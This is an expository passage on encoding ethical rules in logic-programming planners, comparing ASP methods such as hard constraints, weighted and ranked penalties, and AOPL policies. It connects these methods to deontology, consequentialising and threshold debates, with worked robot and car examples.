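Tests that remove one harm at a time also have trouble with redundant causes, as in Lindner and colleagues' lamp and candle example. If an agent pushes two men in front of the trolley when either would have stopped it, neither death counts as a means, because the trolley would have stopped without it. The agent could therefore pass the test by doing more harm than necessary. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual has the same weakness unless the programmer asks about both deaths together. Berreby and colleagues' rules follow a chain from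 each death, so they forbid the push.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a version for planners, which takes the agent's intention from its goal. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of an action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. This definition would wrongly exclude the death on the footbridge as a means, because the plan contains only the push and no later action depends on the death. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) cites the group's later work on virtue ethics and on a formal model of self-sacrifice.

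### Harm by doing nothing

In the 2015 trolley program, the agent must either push the man or pull the switch. Berreby and colleagues report that only pulling the switch is permissible, but the program doesn't include doing nothing as an option. If a programmer added that option, the rules would permit it, because they forbid only actions that occur.

Their 2018 paper makes *omissions* events in their own right. An omission occurs when an agent could have performed an action and did not. It changes nothing in the world, but for the purpose of tracing causes it has the opposite effects to the action:

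```
effect(omit(A), F)      :- effect(A, neg(F)).
effect(omit(A), neg(F)) :- effect(A, F).
```

Closing the gate would make `gate_open` false, so failing to close it has `gate_open` as an effect. The waste can reach the lake only if the gate is open, so a causal chain connects the robot's omission to the failure of the waterworks.

Counting omissions as causes makes "do not cause a death" much more demanding. An idle robot omits every action it could have performed, and any of those omissions may start a causal chain that leads to a death. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning children would have no permissible plan. The alternative is to write rescue as a separate duty, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do when they state that the agent ought to save the people on the track. Such a duty can have its own exceptions and priority.

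Berreby and colleagues also distinguish causing from *enabling*. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action but does not cause the harm. A planner forbidden to cause harm could therefore still give someone the information or tools to harm someone else, unless another rule covers enabling.

Once the program has found a causal link, it can run counterfactual tests on alternative simulations:

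- Would the outcome have been avoided if only this choice had been different?
- Was this choice the only way to bring it about?
- Was the outcome bound to happen without it?
- Did the choice make the outcome unavoidable?

The answers do not cancel the link, but they may raise or lower the agent's responsibility. Berreby and colleagues give the example of a gangster who commits a murder on orders and pleads that another gang member would have done it otherwise. It still seems right to condemn him. Sarmiento and colleagues' definition does not cover preventing or enabling, which they leave to future work.

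### Which plans get through?

The table shows who counts as a cause of the village's loss of water. Sarmiento and colleagues state their own verdicts and the but-for verdicts on the two factories. The other entries follow from the rules.

| Account | Together | In turn | Open gate: is the robot a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues | Both factories | Both factories | No in 2017, yes in 2018 |
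| Sarmiento and colleagues | Both factories | Speaker factory only | No |
| But-for test | Neither | Neither | Yes |

Suppose each factory has its own planner, which is given the other factory's plan and must not cause the village to lose its water. The but-for test allows each planner to start production, because the village would lose its water to the other factory anyway. The village then loses its water, although neither planner has broken the rule. The chain rules and the NESS definition block both plans when the factories start together. When they start in turn, NESS blocks the speaker factory's plan and allows the medicine factory's.

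The same difference also affects a plan's total weight. Suppose the medicine saves 10 patients and the shortage harms 50 families, with each patient saved adding 1 and each family harmed subtracting 1. If the factories start in turn, the medicine factory's plan has a total weight of 10 − 50 = −40 under the chain rules and 10 under NESS.

NESS gives the more plausible account of who caused the shortage, but if it were the planner's only constraint, the medicine factory could make its plan pass by delaying production until the speaker factory had polluted the lake. In Sarmiento and colleagues' story, the second discharge doubles the pollution, which in reality might prolong the village's water shortage. Their model records only whether the lake is over the threshold, so the extra pollution doesn't affect the verdict. To account for it, the programmer would need fluents for the level of pollution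 or the length of the shortage.

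## How does a planner weigh broken rules against outcomes?

Once a planner knows which rules a plan breaks and what the plan brings about, it still needs a way to compare a plan that breaks a rule with one that has a worse outcome. The medicine robot can break the closure and arrive in 4 minutes, or break nothing and arrive in 9. Suppose that entering the closed corridor carries a penalty of 3 and that each minute costs 1. The programmer can combine these costs in four ways:

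- A *hard filter* removes every plan that breaks the rule, and the solver picks the fastest of the rest.
- A *ranked order* puts penalties and minutes on different levels.
- A *weighted sum* puts both on the same level and adds them up.
- A *cap* limits one quantity while the solver minimises the other.

The earlier robot programs already contain the first three. A cap of 10 minutes needs these lines:

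```
:- #sum { M, T : occ(go(R), T), route(R, M) } > 10.
:~ occ(go(R), T), closed(R).  [3@1, closure, R, T]
```

The first line adds up the minutes of every trip in the plan and removes the plan if the total is above 10. The second line makes the solver look for the remaining plan with the smallest penalty.

| Method | Corridor | Lobby | Choice | Choice if the lobby is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
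| Hard filter | Excluded | 9 | Lobby | No plan |
| Ranked order, penalty first | 3, then 4 | 0, then 9 | Lobby | Corridor |
| Ranked order, minutes first | 4, then 3 | 9, then 0 | Corridor | Corridor |
| Weighted sum | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Corridor | Corridor |
| At most 10 minutes, least penalty | 3 | 0 | Lobby | Corridor |
| At most 8 minutes, least penalty | 3 | Excluded | Corridor | Corridor |
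| Penalty of at most 2, least time | Excluded | 9 | Lobby | No plan |

When the lobby is blocked, every method except the hard filter and the cap on penalties sends the robot through the closed corridor. That may be right if the corridor is closed because of a wet floor but wrong if it is closed because of an infection.

A small change in the cap can change whether the robot obeys a rule. Lowering the limit from 9 minutes to 8 makes it ignore the closure. The planner also treats all times within the limit as equal, so it ranks a 5-minute permitted route no higher than a 9-minute one unless the programmer adds the minutes again at a lower priority level.

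### How large a weight imitates a higher level?

A weighted sum can reproduce a ranked order if the weight on the broken rule is large enough. For the robot's two plans, the weight must be above 5. If d is the smallest possible nonzero difference in penalty between two plans, and D is the largest possible difference in minutes, then multiplying all penalties by k gives the same order as comparing penalties before minutes whenever k × d > D. Here d is 3 and D is 5, so k = 2 is enough.

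The right multiplier depends on every plan the robot could follow. Suppose the hospital opens a permitted route through the grounds that takes 30 minutes. D is now 26, so k must be at least 9. If the programmer leaves k at 2 and the lobby is blocked, the corridor's total is 6 + 4 = 10 and the grounds' total is 30, so the robot enters the closed corridor even though a permitted route is open. Under a ranked order, it would go through the grounds.

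The weights also grow quickly with the number of levels. If the total on each of three levels can be anything from 0 to 99, the weights have to be 1, 100 and 10,000. Levels avoid this arithmetic, but they cannot express an exchange rate, such as a closure being worth at most a three-minute delay.

### A language for policies

The *Authorization and Obligation Policy Language* (AOPL), which Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008, keeps the rules of conduct separate from the method of weighing them. A policy for the robot might look like this:

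```
closure(R): normally ¬permitted(go(R)) if closed(R)
urgent(R):  normally permitted(go(R))  if alarm
prefer(urgent(R), closure(R))
carry:      obl(load) if at(pharmacy), ¬loaded
```

The word before the colon is the rule's label. Statements with "normally" are defeasible, and `prefer` determines which of two defeasible rules wins when both apply. So when the alarm sounds, the closure no longer applies, and the robot may use the corridor without breaking any rule. The last statement is *strict*, meaning it has no exceptions. A strict rule overrides any defeasible rule that conflicts with it. AOPL also has `obl(¬e)`, an obligation to refrain from action e, and `¬obl(e)`, which means that e is not obligatory.

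AOPL does not treat "not permitted to do e" and "obliged not to do e" as equivalent. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) points out that a policy can therefore make the same action both obligatory and not permitted. To make "not permitted" and "obliged not to" equivalent, a programmer has to add rules that derive each from the other.

A policy classifies each individual action as explicitly permitted, prohibited, or *underspecified*, meaning neither. Under the robot's policy, driving through the lobby is normally underspecified because no statement covers open routes. This classification works only if the policy has exactly one answer set in every state, so ambiguous policies need repair first.

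Harders and Inclezan used these categories in 2023 to define three *behaviour modes* for a planner:

- **Safe:** never take a prohibited action. Among the remaining plans, maximise the percentage of explicitly permitted actions, then choose the shortest.
- **Normal:** never take a prohibited action. Choose the shortest plan, then maximise the percentage of explicitly permitted actions.
- **Risky:** choose the shortest plan and ignore the policy.

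Safe and Normal agents combine a hard filter with a ranked order. Putting the percentage of permitted actions first in that order is odd, though, because it gives a Safe agent a reason to pad its plans. A plan with one permitted and one underspecified action scores 50%, and adding two pointless permitted actions raises it to 75%.

In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Glaze and Inclezan (2025) tested the modes on a simulated mining robot that has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, on a grid of nine squares. They added a rule that the Safe robot may enter only low-risk squares and the Normal robot only low-risk or medium-risk ones. The Safe plan took 14 steps and the Normal plan 12. The Risky plan took 7, because the robot could enter any square and collected the silver before the gold.

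In this system, a human controller can also change the mode partway through. The robot then replans from that step, and the program evaluates earlier actions by the mode in force at the time. A robot that started in Safe mode and was switched to Normal at step 3 and Risky at step 7 finished in 10 steps.

### Penalties for broken rules

The Risky mode treats all plans of the same length as equal, however many rules they break. Tummala and Inclezan give the example of a self-driving car with three four-step plans, any of which a Risky agent may choose. In the first, the car fails to stop for pedestrians. In the second, it enters a road marked "Do not enter" and later drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. The third is the same as the second, except that the car keeps to the 45 mph limit.

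Their extension of AOPL attaches a number to each rule, as in `penalty(closure(R), 3)`. A translator written in Python turns the policy into ASP facts and rules, and the program then works out which policy rules apply at each step. It recognises three cases of non-compliance, shown here in simplified notation:

```
% The agent does something that is not permitted.
add_penalty(R, P, T) :- penalty(R, P), applies(R, T),
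                        head(R, neg(permitted(A))), occ(A, T).

% The agent fails to do something obligatory.
add_penalty(R, P, T) :- penalty(R, P), applies(R, T),
                        head(R, obl(A)), action(A), not occ(A, T).

% The agent does something it is obliged not to do.
add_penalty(R, P, T) :- penalty(R, P), applies(R, T),
                        head(R, obl(neg(A))), occ(A, T).
```

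R is the policy rule, P the penalty, T the time step and A the action. The result includes the label of the broken rule, so a user can see which rule each penalty point came from. An action that breaks two rules receives both penalties. If a programmer writes the same ban as both "not permitted" and "obliged not to", with a penalty for each, an action that breaks the ban is penalized twice.

An agent can break strict rules as well as defeasible ones. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, which builds on this work, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) stress that a strict prohibition differs from a hard constraint in ASP because a plan that violates the prohibition incurs a penalty but remains available.

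Tummala and Inclezan replace the earlier modes with two that rank time and penalties differently. In *emergency* mode, the duration of a plan's actions (not the number of steps) takes priority over its penalties, and *non-emergency* mode reverses that order. They also describe a version in which the agent minimises penalties subject to a time limit.

### A drive across town

The main example is a simplified town with 14 locations and 11 policy rules. Driving between two neighbouring locations takes 5 units of time above 55 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at 35 mph or less. Stopping takes 2 units. Where the limit is below 55 mph, the car may exceed it by up to 5 mph. Beyond that, the penalty is 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 and 3 points for 20 or more. The penalty for ignoring a "Do not enter" sign is also 3 points.

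The car has to get from location 6 to location 10. There is a "Do not enter" sign at location 8, and a school bus has stopped between locations 14 and 13.

| | Emergency mode | Non-emergency mode |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 6, 8, 7, 9, 10 | 6, 11, 12, 14, 13, 10 |
| Speeds in mph | 45, 85, 45, 85 | 15, 65, 15, stop at 14, 25, 15 |
| Penalty | 15 | 0 |
| Time | 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 30 | 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 |

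The emergency plan gets 3 points for the sign and 3 for speeding on each of its four roads. The other plan breaks no rules and includes waiting for the bus.

These plans are extremes because neither mode trades time against penalty points. In emergency mode the car would accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save one unit of time, and in non-emergency mode it would accept any delay to avoid one point. With a weighted sum, the emergency plan would beat the other if a penalty point counted for less than about 2.5 units of time (37 ÷ 15). A third plan, such as obeying the sign but speeding on one road, might beat both. A time cap could also lead to a compromise like this. With a limit of 67 or more, the car would obey every rule, and with any lower limit it would have to break at least one.

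The printed rules allow a better plan than the emergency plan. Driving at 85 mph on all four roads would cut the time from 30 to 20 without adding to the penalty, since driving at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone already incurs the maximum of 3 points. The car never exceeds 45 mph on a road with a 15 mph limit in any plan that Tummala and Inclezan print, so their program may contain a restriction that the description leaves out.

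### Stopping for pedestrians at 85 mph

Tummala and Inclezan didn't want an emergency to justify running people over. They therefore raised the penalty for ignoring pedestrians or a stopped school bus to 50 points, marked it as high, and added a hard constraint:

```
:- add_penalty(R, H, T), high_penalty(H).
```

Here the hard constraint alone rules out plans, and the number 50 is only a label. For trolley problems, in which every option harms someone, the paper suggests replacing the hard constraint with a weak constraint on level 3, above both time and ordinary penalties. The final design therefore uses two rules as hard filters and ranks the others.

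One of the test scenarios shows how narrow the filter is. The car has to drive from location 6 through location 5 to location 4 in emergency mode, and pedestrians are crossing at location 5 when it arrives. The speed limit is 25 mph on the first road and 15 mph on the second. The car drives to the crossing at 85 mph, stops for the pedestrians, and continues at 45 mph. In the older framework's Risky mode, it drives to the crossing at 65 mph and continues without stopping.

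The stop shows that the design prevents the one kind of harm that the rule describes. Tummala and Inclezan present it as evidence that their design prevents harm to humans, but the model doesn't include braking distance or the risk of an accident, so approaching a crossing at 60 mph over the limit is an ordinary 3-point offence. The solver may also return either 65 or 85 mph on that road, because both speeds take 5 units of time and incur 3 points. Finer scales for time and penalties would break the tie, although in emergency mode a finer time scale alone would favour the higher speed.

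The program also adds a penalty at every time step in which the agent breaks a rule. This often makes sense for an unmet obligation, because the penalty grows with the delay. For a forbidden action, however, the total depends on how the programmer divides up the world. Driving down a long road at 85 mph adds 3 penalty points if the map treats the road as one stretch, but 9 if it divides the same road into three.

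How the programmer divides a route can change the choice of plan. Under the weighted sum, the medicine robot takes the closed corridor, with a penalty of 3 for breaking the closure plus 4 minutes of travel, for a total of 7. If the programmer splits the corridor into two halves of 2 minutes each, that route would break the closure twice and its total would rise to 6 + 4 = 10, so the robot goes through the lobby instead. A penalty proportional to the time or distance travelled in the corridor would avoid this problem.

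### Tests on rooms and roads

Tummala and Inclezan compared their framework with that of Harders and Inclezan on 14 scenarios in a building and 13 in the town. The building has nine rooms, with locked doors, one-way doors, fires and contamination. Its policy includes rules such as "use the key before the badge" and "do not enter a burning room without protective equipment". Both frameworks used the same solver on the same computer. The table gives the range of running times across scenarios and modes, with each time averaged over 10 runs.

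| Scenarios | Older framework | With penalties | With penalties, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 in the building | 2.3 to 3.4 s | 0.15 to 0.42 s | Not reported |
| 10 in the town, six possible speeds | 0.6 to 1.8 s | 3.6 to 5.5 s | 2.6 to 3.4 s |
| 3 in the town, eleven possible speeds | 0.6 to 1.2 s | 12.6 to 18.6 s | 4.5 to 6.0 s |

In the building, the new framework was roughly ten times as fast as the older one. Tummala and Inclezan think this is because the older one computes percentages of permitted actions. In the town, the new framework was several times slower, because the solver has to choose a speed for every road and keeps finding slightly better plans. Going from six speeds to eight raised the time for the first scenario in non-emergency mode from 3.9 to 10.0 seconds. The improved version saves time by ignoring policy rules about actions that the agent cannot physically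 perform at a given step.

There is less evidence about the quality of the plans. In the building, both frameworks produced plans of the same length in every scenario. In the town, the emergency plans were longer than the Risky ones in 6 of the 13 scenarios, which Tummala and Inclezan attribute to stops for pedestrians and school buses. They also found that the older framework sometimes drove at 5 mph where the limit was 25, which is unsurprising because it counts steps and ignores speed. Their results tables list times and lengths but no penalties, so it is hard to tell how often the new framework found a less serious way to break the rules. Both domains are small, and the penalties are illustrative. Tummala and Inclezan say experts in ethics and traffic regulation would have to set them in practice.

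### Putting goals and rules in one sum

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier ASP system that uses a weighted sum throughout. The agent has several goals, which may conflict, and a plan must achieve at least one of them. A plan's utility is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the total penalties for the *norms*, or rules of conduct, that it violates. Actions take time and can overlap. Each norm takes effect when the agent completes a certain action and lasts until a deadline.

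In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. Building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock is forbidden, at a cost of 5. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop the water supply within 2 time units or incur a cost of 10. They show three plans:

- Run the hospital only: 25.
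- Run the hospital and organise the camp, but break the ban on building twice: 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33.
- Run the hospital and organise the camp without breaking a norm: 25 + 18 = 43.

The plan worth 33 builds only one shelter. It breaks the ban twice because the agent detects shocks twice shortly before building, and each detection starts a new ban. In the plan worth 43, the agent leaves out those two checks. The ban depends on the agent's own act of detecting a shock, so the agent can avoid it by not looking, which is hardly what a rule about earthquakes should encourage. (The printed definition of building a shelter also requires that no shock has been detected, which would rule out both plans for the camp, so the program must differ from it.)

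Shams and colleagues penalize each violated instance of a norm, so an agent that misses a deadline receives the same penalty whether it acts a minute late or never. Tummala and Inclezan instead apply a penalty for each time step. Shams and colleagues prove that the answer sets of their program match the plans under their definition, and they describe their implementation as a proof of concept.

*Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, another paper by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, shows how a weighted sum makes obedience depend on the agent's goals. In its example, an employee can earn a certificate, submit some marking or go on strike. If the company pays for the certificate, the employee must attend a meeting or incur a penalty of 4. Striking rules out both the meeting and the marking.

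| Value of certificate, marking, strike | Best plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 9 | Certificate and strike, skipping the meeting | 8 + 9 − 4 = 13 |
| 5, 7, 7 | Certificate and marking, attending the meeting | 5 + 7 = 12 |

The duty to attend the meeting and the penalty for breaking it are the same in both cases. The employee skips the meeting only when the strike's value exceeds the marking's by more than 4.

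Small penalties can also add up in ways the programmer may not intend. Merhout and Inclezan's program schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies. An understaffed shift incurs a penalty of 5 plus the number of missing nurses, while ignoring a nurse's preference incurs 3. They chose the higher figure because understaffing is a greater threat to the hospital. But a shift that is one nurse short incurs only 6, so if the penalties share a priority level, as the description suggests, the program would leave the shift short to satisfy three preferences. A hard constraint ensures only that no shift is empty. To explain a decision, the program reverses it and checks which penalties would then appear.

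### Filtering by values

A filter can apply to outcomes as well as to actions. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, describe a planner in Prolog that gives an agent a threshold for each of its values, such as privacy or security. Each fact about the world has a score for each value, and a fact is acceptable if none of its scores falls below the threshold:

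```
fails(X, V)   :- score(X, V, S), threshold(V, T), S < T.
acceptable(X) :- fact(X), \+ fails(X, _).
```

The names here are simplified, and `\+` is Prolog's sign for default negation. The planner may use an action only if every fact the action makes true is acceptable. It never adds up scores, so a gain in security cannot make up for a loss of privacy. Wyner and colleagues call this *satisficing* consequentialism, which requires outcomes to be good enough, not the best.

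The test has four facts, p1 to p4, of which only p1 is unacceptable. At the start p1 and p2 are true, and the goal is to make p4 true. The planner rejects an action that would achieve p4 but also make p1 true. It finds two other plans, one that removes p1 along the way and one that leaves it in place. The filter rates them as equally good because neither *introduces* an unacceptable fact.

Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter filter, which requires any action with an unacceptable fact among its preconditions to remove that fact. Both plans still pass, because no action in the plan that leaves p1 in place has p1 as a precondition. Like a test of single actions, the filter can rule out steps that make things worse only briefly, such as waking a patient to give a drug.

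All of these planners assume that the agent knows the state it starts from. The *situation calculus*, a logic of actions and their results, can also represent what an agent knows and how it learns more. For example, a car may be unable to stop in time for a pedestrian ahead but able to swerve into a side road where, unknown to the car, two people are crossing. If it ranks plans by the outcomes it knows about, it could swerve and kill two people instead of one. If its available actions include looking left, it can check the side road before deciding. A program can compare only the final outcomes of the plans that reach the goal, or it can consider the whole sequences of actions that lead there. In either case, it can rank duties above outcomes.

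### Stating preferences over whole plans

Son and Pontelli (2005), in *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, designed a language for users' preferences that could also express ethical rules. Its basic unit is a *desire*, a formula that a plan either satisfies or doesn't. Desires can use words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", so they can refer to the whole course of a plan. For the medicine robot, we might write:

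```
keep  = always(¬occ(go(corridor)))
quick = goal(delivered_within_5_minutes)
```

The user can then rank desires. If keep ranks above quick (keep ◁ quick), the robot takes the lobby, and if the order is reversed, it takes the corridor. The robot can succeed without satisfying either desire, so if the lobby is blocked, it still delivers the medicine through the corridor. Son and colleagues explain that the implementation turns preferences into numerical weights, and the solver maximises the total weight of the satisfied desires. Because each desire is either satisfied or not, doubling the weight at each rank is enough to preserve the ranking. With three desires, weights of 4, 2 and 1 work because 4 is greater than 2 + 1.

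The language can also combine preferences without ranking them. Under `keep & quick`, one plan is better than another only if it is better by both preferences. The lobby plan satisfies only `keep` and the corridor plan satisfies only `quick`, so neither is better.

In *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith object that Son and Pontelli's language leaves too many plans incomparable in this way, because it records the order of a user's preferences but not how far apart they are. In Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith's language, the user gives each alternative a level, for example from 0 (fully satisfied) to 1 (not satisfied at all). A delivery within 5 minutes might get 0, one within 10 minutes 0.3, and entering the closed corridor 1. The user can then rank the preferences, add up their levels, or judge each plan by its worst level.

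The lobby plan has levels of 0 for the closure and 0.3 for time, and the corridor plan has 1 and 0. The lobby plan is better whether the user compares the sums, 0.3 against 1, or the worst levels. The corridor plan is better only if the user ranks time first. Bienvenu and colleagues' method can compare any two plans, but the user has to decide how much worse a 9-minute delivery is than a 4-minute one.

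## Is a prohibition encoded as a penalty still a prohibition?

A planner that minimises penalties for broken rules will break a rule once if doing so prevents two later breaches. Suppose the medicine robot has promised one delivery today and two tomorrow. It can't recharge before then, and its battery will last for either today's long trip or both of tomorrow's short ones. In this weak constraint, `breaks(G, P, D)` means that agent G breaks promise P on day D:

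```
:~ breaks(G, P, D).  [1@2, G, P, D]
```

Keeping today's promise carries a penalty of 2 and breaking it carries a penalty of 1, so the robot breaks it. Many deontologists would say that the robot should keep today's promise, even though this leads to more broken promises overall. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers this refusal to trade one violation against others a central feature of deontology. In his example, you may not tell a lie now even if you will otherwise tell five equally wrong lies later.

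### The paradox of deontology

In Robert Nozick's terms, such a duty is a *side constraint*, a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) describes someone who can prevent another person from killing two innocent people only by killing one. Killing the one is wrong if the right to life is a side constraint, but it is right under the "utilitarianism of rights" that Berreby and colleagues took from Nozick, because one violation is better than two.

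Scheffler (1985) calls these duties *agent-centred restrictions* and finds an "air of paradox" in them. Breaking such a restriction is at least sometimes wrong, even when doing so would minimise the total number of violations and make no other moral difference. But if violations are bad enough to forbid, fewer of them would seem to be better, and it is hard to see why an agent may not commit one to reduce the total.

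One reply is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe does, because he is responsible for his own promise and not for theirs. This reply doesn't help with the robot's battery, though, because the robot made all three promises.

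Frances Kamm's reply starts from the person whom the act would wrong. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, explains that for Kamm people have a status of inviolability that our actions cannot affect. Killing one person to prevent two killings would reduce the number of violations, but it wouldn't make anyone more inviolable. This reply also applies to an agent's own later violations. Bruns (2021), who defends a related view, points out that it leads to a second puzzle, because it can seem wrong to care about anything except minimising severe harm when that harm awaits a greater number of people. Bruns answers that our moral standing has priority over what might happen to us, which is more convincing for killing than for a missed delivery.

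### Restating duties as outcomes

To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to restate it as a ranking of outcomes, so that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Brown quotes Dreier's recipe from *Structures of normative theories* (1993), which is to build the features of an action that are relevant under the theory into the action's consequences. A ban on breaking promises becomes the claim that a broken promise is a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, a broken promise gets a negative weight that outranks everything else. A programmer does the same thing by writing a duty as a weak constraint at a higher priority level. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible moral theory.

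To reproduce Abe's duty, consequentialisers usually give each agent a separate ranking, in which that agent's own violations count for more. Schroeder notes that a ban on lying now to prevent one's own later lies requires more than this. My lie today has to be many times worse than my lie tomorrow, and infinitely worse if the ban is absolute. As a claim about value, this is hard to believe. In a program, it is only a choice of levels:

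```
self(r1).

% Version 1: count only this robot's broken promises.
:~ breaks(G, P, D), self(G).  [1@2, P, D]

% Version 2: also put earlier days on higher levels.
:~ breaks(G, P, D), self(G).  [1@3-D, P, D]
```

Today is day 0 and tomorrow is day 1, so the second version puts today's promise on level 3 and tomorrow's on level 2. The table compares the two versions with the original constraint. It also includes a case like Abe's, in which tomorrow's promises belong to two other robots that can keep them only if this robot gives up its charge today.

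| What the program counts | Other robots made tomorrow's promises | This robot made tomorrow's promises |
|---|---|---|
| All broken promises | Breaks today's promise | Breaks today's promise |
| This robot's broken promises | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| This robot's broken promises, earlier days first | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The original constraint preserves only the idea that broken promises are bad. Indexing violations to the agent also preserves the ban on doing wrong to prevent someone else's wrong. Preserving the ban on doing wrong now to prevent one's own later wrongs requires the program to take account of time as well.

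Counting only today's violations and planning again each morning would be simpler, but the robot could then promise two wards a delivery at the same hour tomorrow, since making those promises breaks no promise today. Putting earlier days on higher priority levels avoids this, because tomorrow's violations still count when plans tie on today's. However, a trivial promise today then outranks any number of serious ones tomorrow. The programmer can fix this by ranking promises first by importance and then by day.

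A hard constraint would not settle the battery case. The rule `:- breaks(r1, P, D).` removes both plans, because each breaks a promise, and leaves the robot with no plan. To make the robot keep today's promise, the constraint would have to apply to day 0 only.

### Which theories resist

Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if its outcome ranks at least as high as every alternative. He proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

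1. **Agent neutrality:** which of the available outcomes are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
2. **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always right.
3. **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The version of the robot program with the fact `self(r1)` fails the condition of agent neutrality, because another robot running the same program with its own name in that fact would rank the same outcomes differently. Consequentialisers reply that each agent can maximise what is good relative to that agent. Brown objects that many such rankings would then fit the theory equally well, because no choice depends on how one agent's outcomes compare with another's, and so there would be no single good for everyone to maximise. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that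 agent-centred constraints are consistent with agent-neutral value. The dispute matters little to a programmer, since every ranking that fits the theory leads to the same choices.

Dilemmas make more difference to a program. If violating a right is always wrong, an agent that cannot avoid violating one has only wrong options. Lindner and colleagues' Asimovian principle has this result in the lever case. A hard constraint can express this verdict by leaving the program with no answer set. With weak constraints alone, the solver returns the least bad plan as optimal, and the result doesn't show whether that plan is right or only less wrong than the others. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible, so he wouldn't count this as a loss.

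The dominance condition excludes some theories on which an act only has to be good enough. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong and the one worth 100 is right. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum falls to 80, and the options worth 80 and 100 are both right. No fixed set of weights can reproduce this, because the solver calculates each plan's penalty without reference to the others. A programmer could still implement the rule by running the solver once to find the highest total well-being and again to list every plan with at least 80% of it.

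A ranking that gives all the right verdicts may still give the wrong reasons for them. Schroeder notes that a Kantian and a consequentialist can agree that an act is right but disagree about why. The Kantian says that it respects people as ends in themselves, while the consequentialist says that it has the best outcome. This difference is harmless if a planner only has to choose. But if the planner also uses its penalties to explain its choices, its explanation for keeping a promise will be that breaking it carried too high a penalty, which isn't why a Kantian would keep one.

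### When enough is at stake

Many deontologists accept that a duty gives way when the stakes are high enough. This view is called *threshold* or *moderate* deontology. Johnson describes its appeal with two cases. It seems wrong to kill one healthy person to save five dying patients, but it is implausible that killing one bystander to save millions is wrong too. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a programmer could write it as an exception to a hard constraint:

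```
#const limit = 1000.
overridden(A) :- kills(A), saves(A, N), N >= limit.
:- occ(A, T), kills(A), not overridden(A).
```

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes another approach, which makes killing someone 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. In ASP, this takes two weak constraints:

```
:~ occ(A, T), kills(A).  [1000@1, kill, A, T]
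:~ left_to_die(P).       [1@1, die, P]
```

The two programs can choose different plans. Suppose 1,200 people are in danger. One plan kills a bystander and saves all of them, while another kills nobody and saves 700. The exception permits the killing because 1,200 is above the limit, and if the program then minimises deaths, it chooses the first plan. With the weights, the killing carries a penalty of 1,000 and the 500 deaths in the second plan carry a penalty of only 500, so the solver chooses the second plan. That seems the better verdict, since the killing would save only 500 more people. To get the same result from the exception, `saves` would have to count only the lives saved beyond those saved by the best plan that kills nobody.

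A different weakness of the weights is that small penalties on the same level can add up to outweigh a large one, as in the nurse-scheduling program. If the programmer also put minutes of delay on level 1, the planner would prefer a plan that kills someone to one that takes 1,001 minutes longer.

Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. They ask why killing one person should be wrong to save 999 people but permissible to save 1,001. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes Larry Alexander's worry that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples, and that nothing in the theory itself supports them. In a thesis defending moderate deontology, Cook replies that we can locate thresholds without arbitrariness by appealing democratically to people's commonsense moral intuitions. A survey could supply the number for `limit`, but it would not explain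 why outcomes override the duty at that number, which is the part of the objection that concerns the theory.

Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, questions whether a mathematical function is the right way to represent such limits, partly because of how people are supposed to reason when they follow a rule. Someone who rules out killing doesn't normally begin by counting how many lives it would save, but both programs above do this every time.

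### Absolute rules and small risks

An absolute prohibition doesn't need a threshold for how many lives would justify breaking it, but it must deal with risk, because almost any action could kill someone. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three possibilities. If any risk of breaking the rule makes an action wrong, almost everything is wrong. If an action is wrong only when it is certain to break the rule, the rule almost never applies. If the rule applies above some level of risk, two actions that are each permissible alone can be impermissible together.

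In a planner whose actions each have a single result, the programmer decides whether a possible death counts when listing an action's effects. If the death is listed, the planner treats it as certain and rejects the action. If it isn't, the planner ignores it.

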